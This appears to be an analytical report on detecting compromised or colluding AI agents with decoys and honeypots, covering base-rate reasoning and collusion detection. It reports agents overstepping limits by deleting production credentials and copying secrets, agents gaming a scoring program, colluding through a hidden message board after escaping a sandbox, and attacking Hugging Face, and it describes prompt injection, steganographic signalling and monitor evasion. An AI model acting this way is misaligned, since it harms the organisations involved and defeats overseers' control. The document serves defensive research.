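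To identify AI agents, the researchers hid instructions in the login message, in some files and in the output of common commands. One of these texts is written to look like an important message from the agent's user and includes an instruction to run the meaningless command "cat8193". An ordinary attack script ignores it. A person might type the command out of curiosity, so the researchers also timed the reply. Their own test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. The researchers counted a visitor that followed the instructions as a potential AI agent, and one that also answered quickly as a confirmed one.

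Palisade's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents in roughly its first three months. The latest totals on its site, whose chart ends in December 2025, are 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents, or one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions and one confirmed agent per 5.5 million, approximately.

Both ratios are hard to interpret. An AI agent that ignores planted instructions is counted as a script, and one that takes ten seconds to respond is counted as a person, so the server may well have missed some agents. On the other hand, the figure of 14 potential agents counts attempts, which came from only seven addresses. The total includes many repeats, with 156,368 attempts from one address. The figures also predate the ARTEX attack framework.

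Above all, the ratios describe the traffic rather than the agents' behaviour, because nobody knows how many AI agents saw the server and left it alone. A public vault would at least attract less noise, since scripts that try to log in to Linux servers don't send A2A messages.

### Decoys beside the path and on it

*Optional Traps*, by the independent researcher Raditio Ghifiardi, examines what an agent does when it can reach both a decoy and a real weakness. The target was a small web service with made-up records. Any client with a valid key could export the records, and a debug page exposed the real key. The attacking agents could send requests to the service and submit an answer, but could not reach the internet.

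In the first study, the service contained decoys as well as a real weakness, a debug page that exposed a real key. The decoys included a backup file with a fake key and an outdated internal interface mentioned in the service's public files. In one of the two versions tested, this interface returned endless pages of leads. The attacker used a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a local machine, and had one session with each version. Both times it took the real key from the debug page, exported the records within six requests and never opened a decoy.

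A third session had no decoys. The agent also found the key, but kept trying wrong addresses for the export until its three minutes ran out. This was the only attack that failed, even though it involved no deception, so single sessions can establish little about a defence. They do show that an agent can bypass decoys when something better is available.

Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put the bait in its place. The second study used a smaller model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, in 20 trials. Each trial had one session with each of three versions of the service, for a total of 60 sessions.

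| Version | What the debug page returned | Successful exports | Attackers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Defended | A fake key that raised an alert when used | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the defended version, when a client used the fake key, a gateway blocked that client for 15 minutes. The one attacker that escaped had read the bait, but it presented a key that the service did not recognise and then spent its remaining turns on a missing page.

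The hardened version is the control. Without it, the fall from 20 exports to none would look like the decoy's achievement. Ghifiardi compared the versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the trials in which two versions had different outcomes. The baseline and defended versions differed in all 20 trials, always in the same direction. If the defence made no difference, each of these trials would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability of such a one-sided result would be

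2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.0000019.

The hardened and defended versions had the same result in every trial, so there is no sign that the decoy prevented anything. It had little chance to, because hardening alone had already reduced exports to zero. A decoy might still help where hardening is incomplete, but Ghifiardi did not test that case. The true export rate could also be above zero, since there were only 20 trials. For no exports in n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval he used is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 16.1% for 20 trials.

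Contact with the decoys rose from none in two sessions to 19 in 20 when the bait replaced the leak. The placement may not explain the whole increase, because the model and the task also changed. In the second study, the task instructions specified which pages to explore and where the export was, which practically led the agent to the bait. Ghifiardi himself warns against comparing the two numbers. A cleaner test would keep the model and the task the same and move only the fake key.

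The idea is still plausible, and it probably applies to vault. Suppose a hidden instruction directs the ticket agent to get the customer database. If the agent already has a working password, it will use that and never contact vault. Only agents without the access they need have a reason to contact vault, so it should catch more of them in a company where real credentials are hard to get.

### The honest agent that took the bait

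The fourth study in *Optional Traps* comes closest to a multi-agent system. Groups of agents with roles such as reconnaissance and exploitation attacked the defended service, while one honest agent in each group was supposed to use it normally. Every agent had a signed identity, so the gateway could cut off one without affecting the rest. Ghifiardi ran the exercise once with scripted agents and three times with agents that used models.

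In the first exercise with models, the honest agent ran on the small Qwen model and had the correct key in its instructions. It still opened the debug page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. In total, the gateway cut off five of the six agents.

The second exercise produced little evidence about decoys, because six agents shared one local copy of the 9.7-billion-parameter model and managed about five turns each in their three minutes. The last exercise had a larger budget, and the gateway cut off three of five attackers 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service gave them the bait. It then refused 58 further requests from them while the other agents kept their access. The honest agent saw the fake key and did not use it. No agent exported any records, but this was not entirely due to the defence, because the agents sent all 90 of their export requests to an address that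 did not exist.

Of the two honest agents known to have seen the bait, one used it. Two agents are far too few to estimate a rate, and larger models may follow their instructions more closely. But this is direct evidence that an agent with no bad instructions and no need for the bait can still take it. The same could happen with a decoy that isn't a web page. The ticket agent could have a working password and still ask vault for a better one.

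### Agents that name a trap and attack it

A much-cited rate for AI models comes from *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by Horizon3, a company that sells automated attack testing. It summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton in which 21 models fell for traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers.

The models answered questions and did not attack anything. Each of the 174 questions showed them material that an attacker might collect, such as a list of files or a web server's response, and they marked the lines they would exploit. Some lines were harmless, some contained real weaknesses and some were bait. The study has 10,962 such decisions, which works out at three per model for each question. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

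Some of the gap between models and people may reflect a general readiness to mark lines in the questionnaire. Marking a line carries no penalty, and an attacker who marked every line would fall for every trap but also find every weakness. The models found more real weaknesses than the people (77.6% against 44%), and they were about as ready to attack bait as real weaknesses. The rate at which models marked harmless lines would help to test this explanation, but the white paper doesn't give it.

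The paper claims that recognising a trap hardly helps a model avoid it. When a model voiced suspicion in its reasoning, it still attacked 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and took 68%. Across the 21 models, voicing suspicion had almost no correlation with taking bait.

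The quoted examples only partly support this claim. Claude Opus 4.7 did note that an absurdly old server version might be a honeypot, then chose to probe it. But Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys and attacked a third that was also a trap, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that nothing it saw looked like bait. Some of the models may have noticed one trap and missed another, which is a more ordinary mistake than attacking one they had recognised. Roh and colleagues see a related pattern in ARTEX's reports.

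In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, argues that models go for fake login details because they learned to look for such details from public security data. The questionnaire did not test this explanation. Antani also concedes that a capable attacker may still recognise a decoy.

### Attacks on test systems

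Other researchers let agents carry out their attacks. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) ran the earliest peer-reviewed test, described in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. They hid lures, traps and false information on 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, a tool that used GPT-4o to plan its steps, attacked each machine three times with these defences and three times without them.

PentestGPT never got into a defended machine, so the researchers report a 100% success rate for the defence. However, it also failed to get into four of the 11 machines when they had no defences, so those four could not show any effect. On the other seven, it got in on 14 of 21 undefended runs. Each defended machine contained ten planted items of various kinds, so the result doesn't show how much the lures contributed.

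In a separate test, the researchers showed 4,233 altered pieces of text to agents built on four models. On average, the defences succeeded in 55% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Misleading text counted as a success if the false information entered the agent's summary of what it knew. This standard is weaker than Ghifiardi's, because an agent can write down a fake password and never try it. But in 20 trials, PentestGPT consistently followed a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names to the last one.

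Tracebit has tested its own decoys, which it calls canaries, in a mock company account on Amazon's cloud. It has a large stake in the outcome, since it calls AI attackers an existential threat to a company like its own. Brucato (2026) reports the first series of tests in *Webinar*, with 951 runs and ten models. In 95.9% of the runs that led to a compromise, a decoy raised an alert beforehand. The median warning came eight minutes before the attacker's first critical action.

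Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes 152 further runs with five models. The account held about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. Each agent started with a low-privileged account and had instructions to act as an authorised attacker, explore the environment fully and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In one group of runs, the account also contained a decoy secret with text designed to trigger the model's safety refusals. The text touched on dangerous biology for Western models and politically sensitive topics for Chinese ones. Agents gained full control of the account in 57% of runs without the decoy and 5% of runs with it.

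Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that the decoys raised alerts in all cases. Tracebit claims only that no run completed an attack route without raising an alert. That claim can apply only to runs with a decoy, because the comparison group had none. It also leaves out runs in which the agent achieved nothing, and some of those agents may never have read the decoy.

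### Why the rates differ

The table below lists the main results with what each team counted. The last two rows are vendors' own figures.

| Test | Who could meet the decoy | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Agent Honeypot* | Anyone on the internet | Following planted instructions | 14 of 16.6 million interactions |
| *Optional Traps*, bait beside a real leak | One attacking model | Opening a decoy | 0 of 2 sessions |
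| *Optional Traps*, bait in place of the leak | A smaller attacking model | Using the fake key | 19 of 20 sessions |
| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues | Agents on four models, shown altered text | Mostly, false information entering the agent's notes | 55% to 68% |
| *Hacking the Hackers* | 21 models answering questions | Marking bait for attack | 78.5% of bait |
| Brucato | Ten models attacking a cloud account | An alert before the compromise | 95.9% of compromising runs |

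Placement explains part of the pattern. In the questionnaire and the test with altered text, the researchers put the bait directly in front of the model, so the model was certain to encounter it. An agent on a network has to come across the decoy first, and the agent in Ghifiardi's first study never opened one because it had found a real key.

The agents' instructions matter at least as much. Tracebit told its agents to explore fully, and an agent that goes through every stored secret will eventually open the fake one. Thinkst's figure of 100% also comes from agents sent to attack. A support agent asked to summarise one ticket would presumably touch far fewer decoys.

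Instructions can also make agents avoid decoys. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described their traps in the agent's main instructions, the defences' success rate fell from 84% to 1%. But the agent also treated 94% of harmless text as a trap. Brucato also reports that a warning about possible deception can sharply reduce the number of full compromises.

Rates also differ between models, but not in a simple order. In Horizon3's questionnaire, they ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for several models, including Kimi K2.5 from the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 marked 73% of the bait there, yet it never submitted a planted secret in Roh and colleagues' experiments. These are different acts, since an agent that has chosen a line to attack still has plenty of opportunity to check before it reports a secret as genuine. Ghifiardi's models were much smaller than these, so his result of 19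 out of 20 may not hold for a leading model.

None of the controlled tests clearly rewarded an agent for staying undetected. Tracebit asked its agents to be stealthy where possible but scored them on damage, so a run that set off an alert could score as high as a silent one. Horizon3's models had nothing to lose if caught. In *Optional Traps*, an attacker did lose its access when it used the fake key, but nobody had told it beforehand that this would happen. Real attackers who expect to lose weeks of work if caught may give their agents stricter orders to stay hidden. Such orders would probably reduce contact with vault more than with a decoy file, because an agent can hardly expect a message to a stranger to go unnoticed.

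### Detecting an attack and stopping it

A decoy that nearly every attacker touches can still fail to hinder the attack. In the questionnaire study, bait reduced the human testers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but did not significantly reduce the models' attacks on them. The models marked both the bait and the real weakness.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports a series of 773 runs with seven models and a two-hour limit. The comparison group faced ordinary decoys, and 70 of its 71 runs still reached at least one of the attacker's objectives, such as access to protected data. A graphic at the end of the report labels this group "No alert" and describes the attacker as undetected. This is hard to reconcile with the account's decoys, which were there to raise alerts.

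Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap that try to influence the attacker. With all nine in place, 13 of 70 runs reached an objective, and eight of those 13 were by Astra, OpenAI's leading model. One trap was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. For four of the models, this trap by itself reduced successful runs from 39 of 40 to two of 40. Another trap led GLM 5.3 into cracking encrypted files. That model still reached an objective in all ten runs, but its average time to reach the first one rose from four minutes to 31.

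Extra time helps defenders only if they react. Within five minutes, 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary decoys had reached an objective. Tracebit's earlier median warning time of eight minutes may be enough for an automatic response, but it is short for a person who must first read the alert.

The third study in *Optional Traps* showed that an automatic response can be very fast. Ghifiardi connected OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot, to the gateway of his web service on Google Cloud. A test script played the attacker and had a valid access token, so only the alert could stop it. When the script logged in to the honeypot, the gateway cut it off 13 milliseconds after the honeypot recorded the event. The script's next attempt to export records failed no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. Another client then sent 100 ordinary requests, and all of them succeeded.

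This was a single run, and an earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds, so the exact figure means little. The result still suggests that most of the delay comes from waiting for the attacker to use the bait, which took between 39 and 59 seconds in the exercise with groups of agents. In the same test, the gateway rejected forged and replayed alerts, which an attacker could otherwise have used to cut off honest clients.

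Ghifiardi recommends limited and reversible responses, because the honest agent in his other study lost its access too. For vault, this would mean suspending the caller's account for 15 minutes while somebody reads the request. Vault would have to require the company's login, since otherwise there might be no account to suspend.

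## Does contact with a decoy show that an agent is compromised?

While the ticket agent's account is on hold, someone has to decide whether the agent is compromised. Its contact with vault is evidence that it is, but how strong that evidence is depends mostly on how many honest agents also contact vault.

### The classic argument

Applied to agents, the usual argument for honeypots runs as follows:

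1. Vault has no legitimate use.
2. An agent doing its job contacts only services that have a legitimate use.
3. So an agent that contacts vault is not doing its job.
4. An agent that is not doing its job is hostile or compromised.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, applies this reasoning to fake tools and treats any interaction with a honeypot as adversarial by definition.

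Vault has no legitimate use as long as its owner gives it no real work. But an honest agent has a good reason to call vault if it finds vault in the directory and believes its card.

An honest agent may also contact a decoy because it puts the same question to several peers and keeps the first useful answer, or because another agent suggested it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed an agent called Ash sending another agent a link to rules that a stranger controlled, although nobody had told Ash to share it. A recommendation to try vault could spread the same way.

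These honest contacts can look exactly like hostile ones. *AI agents are already exploring your network*, an SC Media commentary by an infrastructure engineer, points out that two agents can make identical tool calls while one does its job and the other maps what it can reach. The engineer reports that no legitimate workflow touched the decoy tools in early deployments, but gives no figures.

Even an agent that has strayed from its job is not necessarily compromised. The honest client in *Optional Traps*, for example, used a fake key although it had a real one. obormot warns that a human developer on a shared machine may also find a planted credential and use it for real work.

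### The base rate

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, of which 10 are compromised. In a month, 60% of the compromised agents and 0.5% of the honest ones contact vault. These numbers are illustrative.

Six compromised agents make contact, along with about five of the 990 honest ones (4.95 on average). The probability that a visitor is compromised is therefore 6 / (6 + 4.95), or about 55%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in general form:

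P(C | V) = P(C) × P(V | C) / [P(C) × P(V | C) + P(H) × P(V | H)]

C means the agent is compromised, H means it is honest, and V means it visits vault. The vertical bar means "given". With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.55.

If 5% of honest agents contact vault, there are 49.5 honest visitors on average, and the probability that a visitor is compromised falls to 6 / 55.5, or about 11%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

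| Assumption | Probability that a visitor is compromised |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 55% |
| 5% of honest agents make contact | 11% |
| 0.25% of honest agents make contact | 71% |
| All compromised agents make contact | 67% |
| Only one agent in 1,000 is compromised | 11% |

Halving the rate at which honest agents contact the decoy makes an alert more convincing than catching every compromised agent would. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reached a similar conclusion about systems that search ordinary logs for attacks. Its example is a network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless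 entry in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even when it catches every intrusion.

Vault avoids much of this problem because it never examines ordinary events. But a modest number of honest visitors may still lead people to ignore its alerts. Axelsson cites research on the operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most would stop trusting an alarm if half its alerts were false. With the original numbers, 45% of vault's alerts would be caused by honest agents.

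The share of honest agents that contact a decoy also depends on how long they are observed. If an honest agent has a 0.1% chance of contacting vault during each task, its chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Even with a low rate per task, many honest agents can contact the decoy in a month.

### What a test with no false alarms can show

The most relevant measurements concern fake tools, not decoy agents. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) gave agents three fake tools, planted fake credentials, and checked whether values such as account numbers were on an approved list. They ran 97 ordinary tasks five times each on GPT-4o-mini, and none of the 485 runs raised an alarm.

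The 95% interval for the true rate extends to 0.79%. If that share of honest agents contacted vault, only 43% of its visitors in the example above would be compromised. The interval may also be too narrow, because running one task five times is not equivalent to testing five different tasks. With 97 independent runs and no alarms, the interval would extend to about 3.8%, and the share of visitors that are compromised would fall to 14%.

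The result also depends on the bait. Rassul and Rashid gave their fake tools names like "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server" so that no honest agent would call them by accident. But hijacked agents often had no need to call them. In 512 attack runs on GPT-4o-mini, 129 attacks succeeded, but the fake tools raised only 15 alerts, compared with 120 from the list of approved values. Vault's ordinary wording should attract more compromised agents than an absurd name would, but also more honest ones.

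### What the visitor does next

Later behaviour can make the evidence much stronger. The calculation is easier with odds, which compare the chance that a visitor is compromised with the chance that it is honest:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | compromised) / P(behaviour | honest)

In the original example, the odds after contact are 6 to 4.95, or about 1.2 to 1. If a compromised visitor is 20 times as likely as an honest one to use a planted credential, seeing the visitor use one raises the odds to about 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the probability had started at 11%, the same behaviour would have raised it to only 71%.

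The factor of 20 is also illustrative, and it is probably far too high for a password that vault itself hands out, since honest agents will often try it. If 90% of compromised visitors and 45% of honest ones try it, the factor is 2, and a 55% probability of compromise rises to only 71%. A factor of 20 is more plausible for a credential in a file that no agent's job involves reading.

An SC Media commentary recommends treating contact with a decoy tool as a sign of reconnaissance and the later use of a planted credential as confirmation of intent. That order is sensible, but the commentary's claim that only one explanation remains after both steps is too strong. A single misunderstanding of a vague task might lead an agent to ask for too much, receive a password and try it. The factor for each new behaviour should therefore compare only visitors that have already shown the earlier ones, or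 the calculation will count the same evidence twice.

The ranking below runs from weakest to strongest evidence. It is based on reasoning about why honest agents might do these things, because nobody has measured the factors for a decoy agent.

| Behaviour | Possible innocent reason | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading vault's card | The agent is choosing a peer | Almost none |
| Asking what vault can do | The card is vague, or the agent is comparing services | Low |
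| Requesting restricted data | The task needs the data, or the agent has asked for too much | Moderate, and higher if the task clearly doesn't need the data |
| Using a honeytoken | The agent takes the credential for a real one | High, unless vault offered it |
| Asking for concealment | Somebody asked the agent to keep a secret | Highest, if the contact is to stay hidden from the agent's owner or the security team |

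Some requests for secrecy are good practice, such as asking vault not to write a password in its log. A request not to alert the security team is much harder to explain innocently. Still, an agent that makes one may be trying to oblige someone. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email program, which lost it access to its owner's mail but left the secret on the mail server.

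### Four causes of the same request

Suppose the ticket agent asks vault for every customer table. There are at least four possible causes:

- **Hostile instructions.** Somebody with no right to the data told the agent to get it.
- **Prompt injection.** The agent read a ticket or document that contained a hidden instruction.
- **A badly specified task.** The agent's owner asked for "a full customer report" and set no limits.
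- **The agent's own choice.** The owner did set limits, but the agent decided that it needed the tables anyway.

Only the first two involve an attacker. In the base-rate example, agents with a badly specified task or a bad idea of their own count as honest.

Shapira and colleagues found that an attacker may need only a conversation to get an agent to act for them. In February 2026, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents that ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and command-line access. They carried out most requests from people who did not own them, as long as the requests did not look harmful.

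The outcome often depended on how a request was worded. When one researcher said that time was running out, Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but passed on the whole email with the number in it. When a researcher used the owner's display name in an existing chat channel, Ash noticed that the account was different, but in a new private channel it accepted the false name and deleted its own memory files on request.

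None of these attacks required a stolen password, and a stranger could presumably have sent Ash to vault in the same way.

Prompt injection was less predictable. A researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to a shared "constitution" in its memory, then edited the document to include orders such as trying to shut down other agents. Ash refused about half the time but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the orders. An investigator who gives an agent the same ticket again in a test environment may therefore miss a hidden instruction. If the instruction works half the time, one harmless replay is weak evidence that it isn't there. The chance of five harmless replays in a row would be about 3%.

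The agents also resisted many attacks. One rejected more than 14 attempts to override its rules with fake system commands. Another, Doug, refused to move a file for a researcher, though Mira agreed to the same request. Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often agents fail, and they gave strangers direct access, against the guidance for the agent software. Their cases show that agents sometimes carry out strangers' requests, but a company with stricter settings may see this much less often.

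Agents can also exceed their tasks when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs and counted actions outside the job's scope. In one case, three of the four agents deleted the only copy of some production credentials when asked to tidy a folder. In paired tests, Claude Code went out of scope 17.1% of the time when its instructions didn't state what it was allowed to do, and never when they did.

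The harness mattered too. Depending on the model, the rate was between 5.4% and 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, but between 0.2% and 4.5% for OpenHands, which asked before continuing. A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. The system deliberately favoured scenarios that had already caused trouble, so this figure is not a base rate. In one scenario, agents asked to migrate a database copied live production credentials into their files. Unlike in the earlier study, OpenHands had the highest rate, 57.2% with the model GLM-5.

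These experiments counted actions on files and credentials, not messages to peers, so their rates don't apply to vault. The reversal for OpenHands is also a reason not to guess a company's honest contact rate from the harness it uses. The test with the company's own agents before deployment would give a better estimate.

### Choosing a response

The company usually has to respond before it knows the cause. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for ordinary intrusion alarms: acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. A rough rule is to suspend an agent if

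p > K / (K + H)

where p is the probability that it is compromised, K is the cost of suspending an honest agent, and H is the harm that suspending a compromised one would prevent. If a 15-minute suspension costs $50 and could prevent $1,000 of damage, it is worthwhile above about 5%. Taking the agent out of service for a week might cost $3,000 and prevent $2,000 of further damage, which would require a probability above 60%. With these invented figures, a visitor at 11% deserves the short suspension, but one at 55% does not yet deserve the long one.

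This fits the advice in *Optional Traps* to treat the use of bait as "high-signal but not conclusive". If an agent only reads vault's card, a log entry is enough, and a question about vault's skills can wait for a routine review. A request for restricted data justifies asking the agent's owner about it, and briefly suspending the agent if it already has access to anything valuable. If the agent uses a honeytoken that vault never offered, or asks vault to hide the contact from the security team, it should be suspended until somebody has found the cause.

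The question should reach the owner through a channel that neither the agent nor an intruder controls. In *Agents of Chaos*, Doug and Mira received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. They checked by messaging that account, where an impostor could have replied.

Once the investigator finds a likely cause, perhaps by checking the logs along the delegation chain, the company can choose a more specific response.

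| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified task | The request fits the owner's wording, and a clear limit stops it | Restore access and rewrite the task |
| The agent's own choice | The owner had ruled the action out, and nothing the agent read suggested it | Remove unnecessary permissions and require approval for new peers |
| Prompt injection | Something the agent read contains the instruction | Keep the agent suspended, remove the text, clean the agent's memory and find other agents that read it |
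| Hostile instructions | Someone without authority gave the order or changed the agent's settings | Suspend the account, replace its credentials and investigate who gave the order |

Telling the agent not to do it again is a weak remedy. After Doug warned Mira about the researcher's file requests, Mira said it would stop complying with them, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files. A limit on the agent's permissions works whether or not it remembers the warning.

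Honest contacts can help the company set those limits. obormot notes that what legitimate agents reach for shows where the real access boundaries need to be. Each case also provides data to replace the invented numbers in the base-rate calculation. If 12 of vault's first 20 visitors turn out to be honest, the company has reason to start its next investigation by assuming about a 40% chance that the visitor is compromised, instead of 55%, provided that its investigators did not mistake compromised agents for honest ones.

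## Can decoys expose agents that work together?

So far, vault's visitors have come one at a time, each with its own probability of being compromised. But suppose the ticket and billing agents work together to copy the customer database. If the billing agent already has a password, neither needs to contact vault, and they can divide the work so that each step looks routine. This is collusion, which means coordinating against the interests of the people the agents serve or the people who oversee them.

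A company could simply read what its agents write to each other. A decoy is worth adding only where reading falls short.

### What messages can hide

Agents can hide a message in ordinary text. Suppose the ticket agent ends each message with either "Regards" or "Kind regards", and the billing agent reads these as 0 and 1. The ticket agent can then pass on a four-digit number in 14 messages, all of which look ordinary to anyone else reading them. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites theoretical work by Schroeder de Witt and others on better methods, which could hide messages so well that nobody could detect them from the text alone.

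As Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warned, agents can also split a harmful job into parts that look harmless. Anderson describes a real case in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Anthropic's model Claude break a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks and give them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the tasks as they ran. A monitor that checks one agent at a time can't detect this kind of splitting unless the defender knows which agents are working together.

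Mohsin and Rahman measured how much colluders reveal in public. They set up committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between the option the evidence supported and a worse one. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to steer the group toward the worse option. In 57% of these runs, none of these members argued for it in public before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from public positions caught 5% of the attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. However, most of the silent attempts failed. In 81% of the attempts that succeeded, at least one colluder had argued for the worse option.

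Another approach is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. Earlier probes separated colluders from honest agents almost perfectly. But in those tests every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the instructions.

Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions to collude but refused. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. Guessing gives 0.5. An existing type of probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the model's input. The probe had mostly detected the instructions to collude rather than the agent's decision to do so.

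A probe trained on agents that had made a free choice detected the decision, but it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a provider usually doesn't have. A decoy doesn't need that access, and an agent that asks it for help has at least taken a step toward colluding. However, it is difficult to get colluders to ask a decoy for help.

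### The Hugging Face message board

The agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face hid very little from anyone who could read their messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which explains how the agents worked together.

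The agents were supposed to work alone on hacking exercises, some of which turned out to have no solution. On July 8, an agent stuck on an unsolvable exercise noticed that it could create folders in a shared software store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It posted a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About 1,200 agents eventually used this board. They mainly wanted to trick the program that scored the exercises, and hoped to learn how it worked from data on Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that were already well established on the board.

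The agents also divided the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that could make them fail their own exercises but would inform the rest.

The messages were full of abbreviations, but the agents had not encrypted them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that staff had found an earlier board on June 27, when they traced a security alert to a set of agents, and had advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company wiped that board when it rebuilt the software store on July 6, and the agents had a new one two days later. So the Hugging Face attack suggests that people can look at agents' messages and miss their importance, but it is poor evidence that colluders will hide their meaning.

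In one case quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an agent judged a peer's uploads to be malicious and decided to stay out of the attack. But Anderson, writing in late August, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

### What a decoy might have recorded

The board had no decoy, so we can only guess what one would have recorded. Suppose OpenAI had connected one more program to the software store, and it had posted a dull folder name offering to help with the exercises. OpenAI says that its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. In such a setting, the classic premise of honeypots holds again because no agent has a legitimate reason to answer, so a single reply would have shown that the isolation had failed.

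The decoy might then have received assignments, which would have shown who was coordinating the work. It might also have given a useful warning. An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of July 10, about 19 hours before agents could read files on the company's servers and about 30 hours before they could run their own code there. Someone reading the log in time could have warned Hugging Face.

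However, a program that copied every folder name would have recorded the same credentials. The decoy would have added only the messages other agents addressed to it. It would also have had to be in the right place, since agents mostly found the board while trying to cheat on exercises they could not solve.

A decoy run by a language model could have joined the attack itself. METR used one of the two models involved in the incident to analyse the transcripts, and found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. A decoy running on that model would have received the recruiters' messages directly. A script that sends prepared replies would have been safer.

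### How GroupGuard questions its suspects

The agents at OpenAI were not supposed to communicate at all, but agents in most multi-agent systems have to, so a defender needs to distinguish collusion from teamwork. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines monitoring with decoy questions to do this. It puts the questions to known members that monitoring has flagged, and does not place a decoy agent in the group.

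The system looks for three kinds of attack. In a false consensus, colluding agents endorse each other's wrong answer to make it look generally accepted. In targeted suppression, they keep attacking one agent until the others stop believing it. In group exclusion, they support each other and reject whatever anyone else proposes.

An auditor labels each message as support, questioning or plain information. It turns the messages into a graph in which each agent is a point and each link has a type and a weight, which stands for the intensity of the exchange. An algorithm then finds clusters of agents that support each other. For a cluster C, the auditor calculates:

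loyalty = total weight of support inside C / number of ordered pairs inside C

aggression = total weight of attacks from C on outsiders / number of member–outsider pairs

dispersion = number of outsiders attacked / number of outsiders

Two suspicion scores combine these figures, with equal weights by default:

false consensus = 0.5 × loyalty + 0.5 × aggression

group exclusion = 0.5 × loyalty + 0.5 × dispersion

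Suppose the ticket and billing agents form a cluster in a group of five, and weights run from 0 to 1. They support each other with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, so loyalty is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. Their attacks on the three outsiders have a total weight of 2.4 across six possible pairs, so aggression is 2.4 / 6 = 0.4. They attacked two of the three outsiders, so dispersion is 0.67. The false consensus score is 0.55 and the group exclusion score is about 0.68. Two honest agents that were right and said so firmly could get the same scores.

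To detect targeted suppression, the auditor first looks for the victim, an agent that receives unusually many attacks, mostly from a few sources, and whose share of supportive messages has dropped sharply. "Unusually many" means more than two standard deviations above the group's average. No agent in a group of five can literally meet this threshold, because one value among five can be at most two standard deviations above their mean, so the program must calculate the threshold in some other way, perhaps over several discussions.

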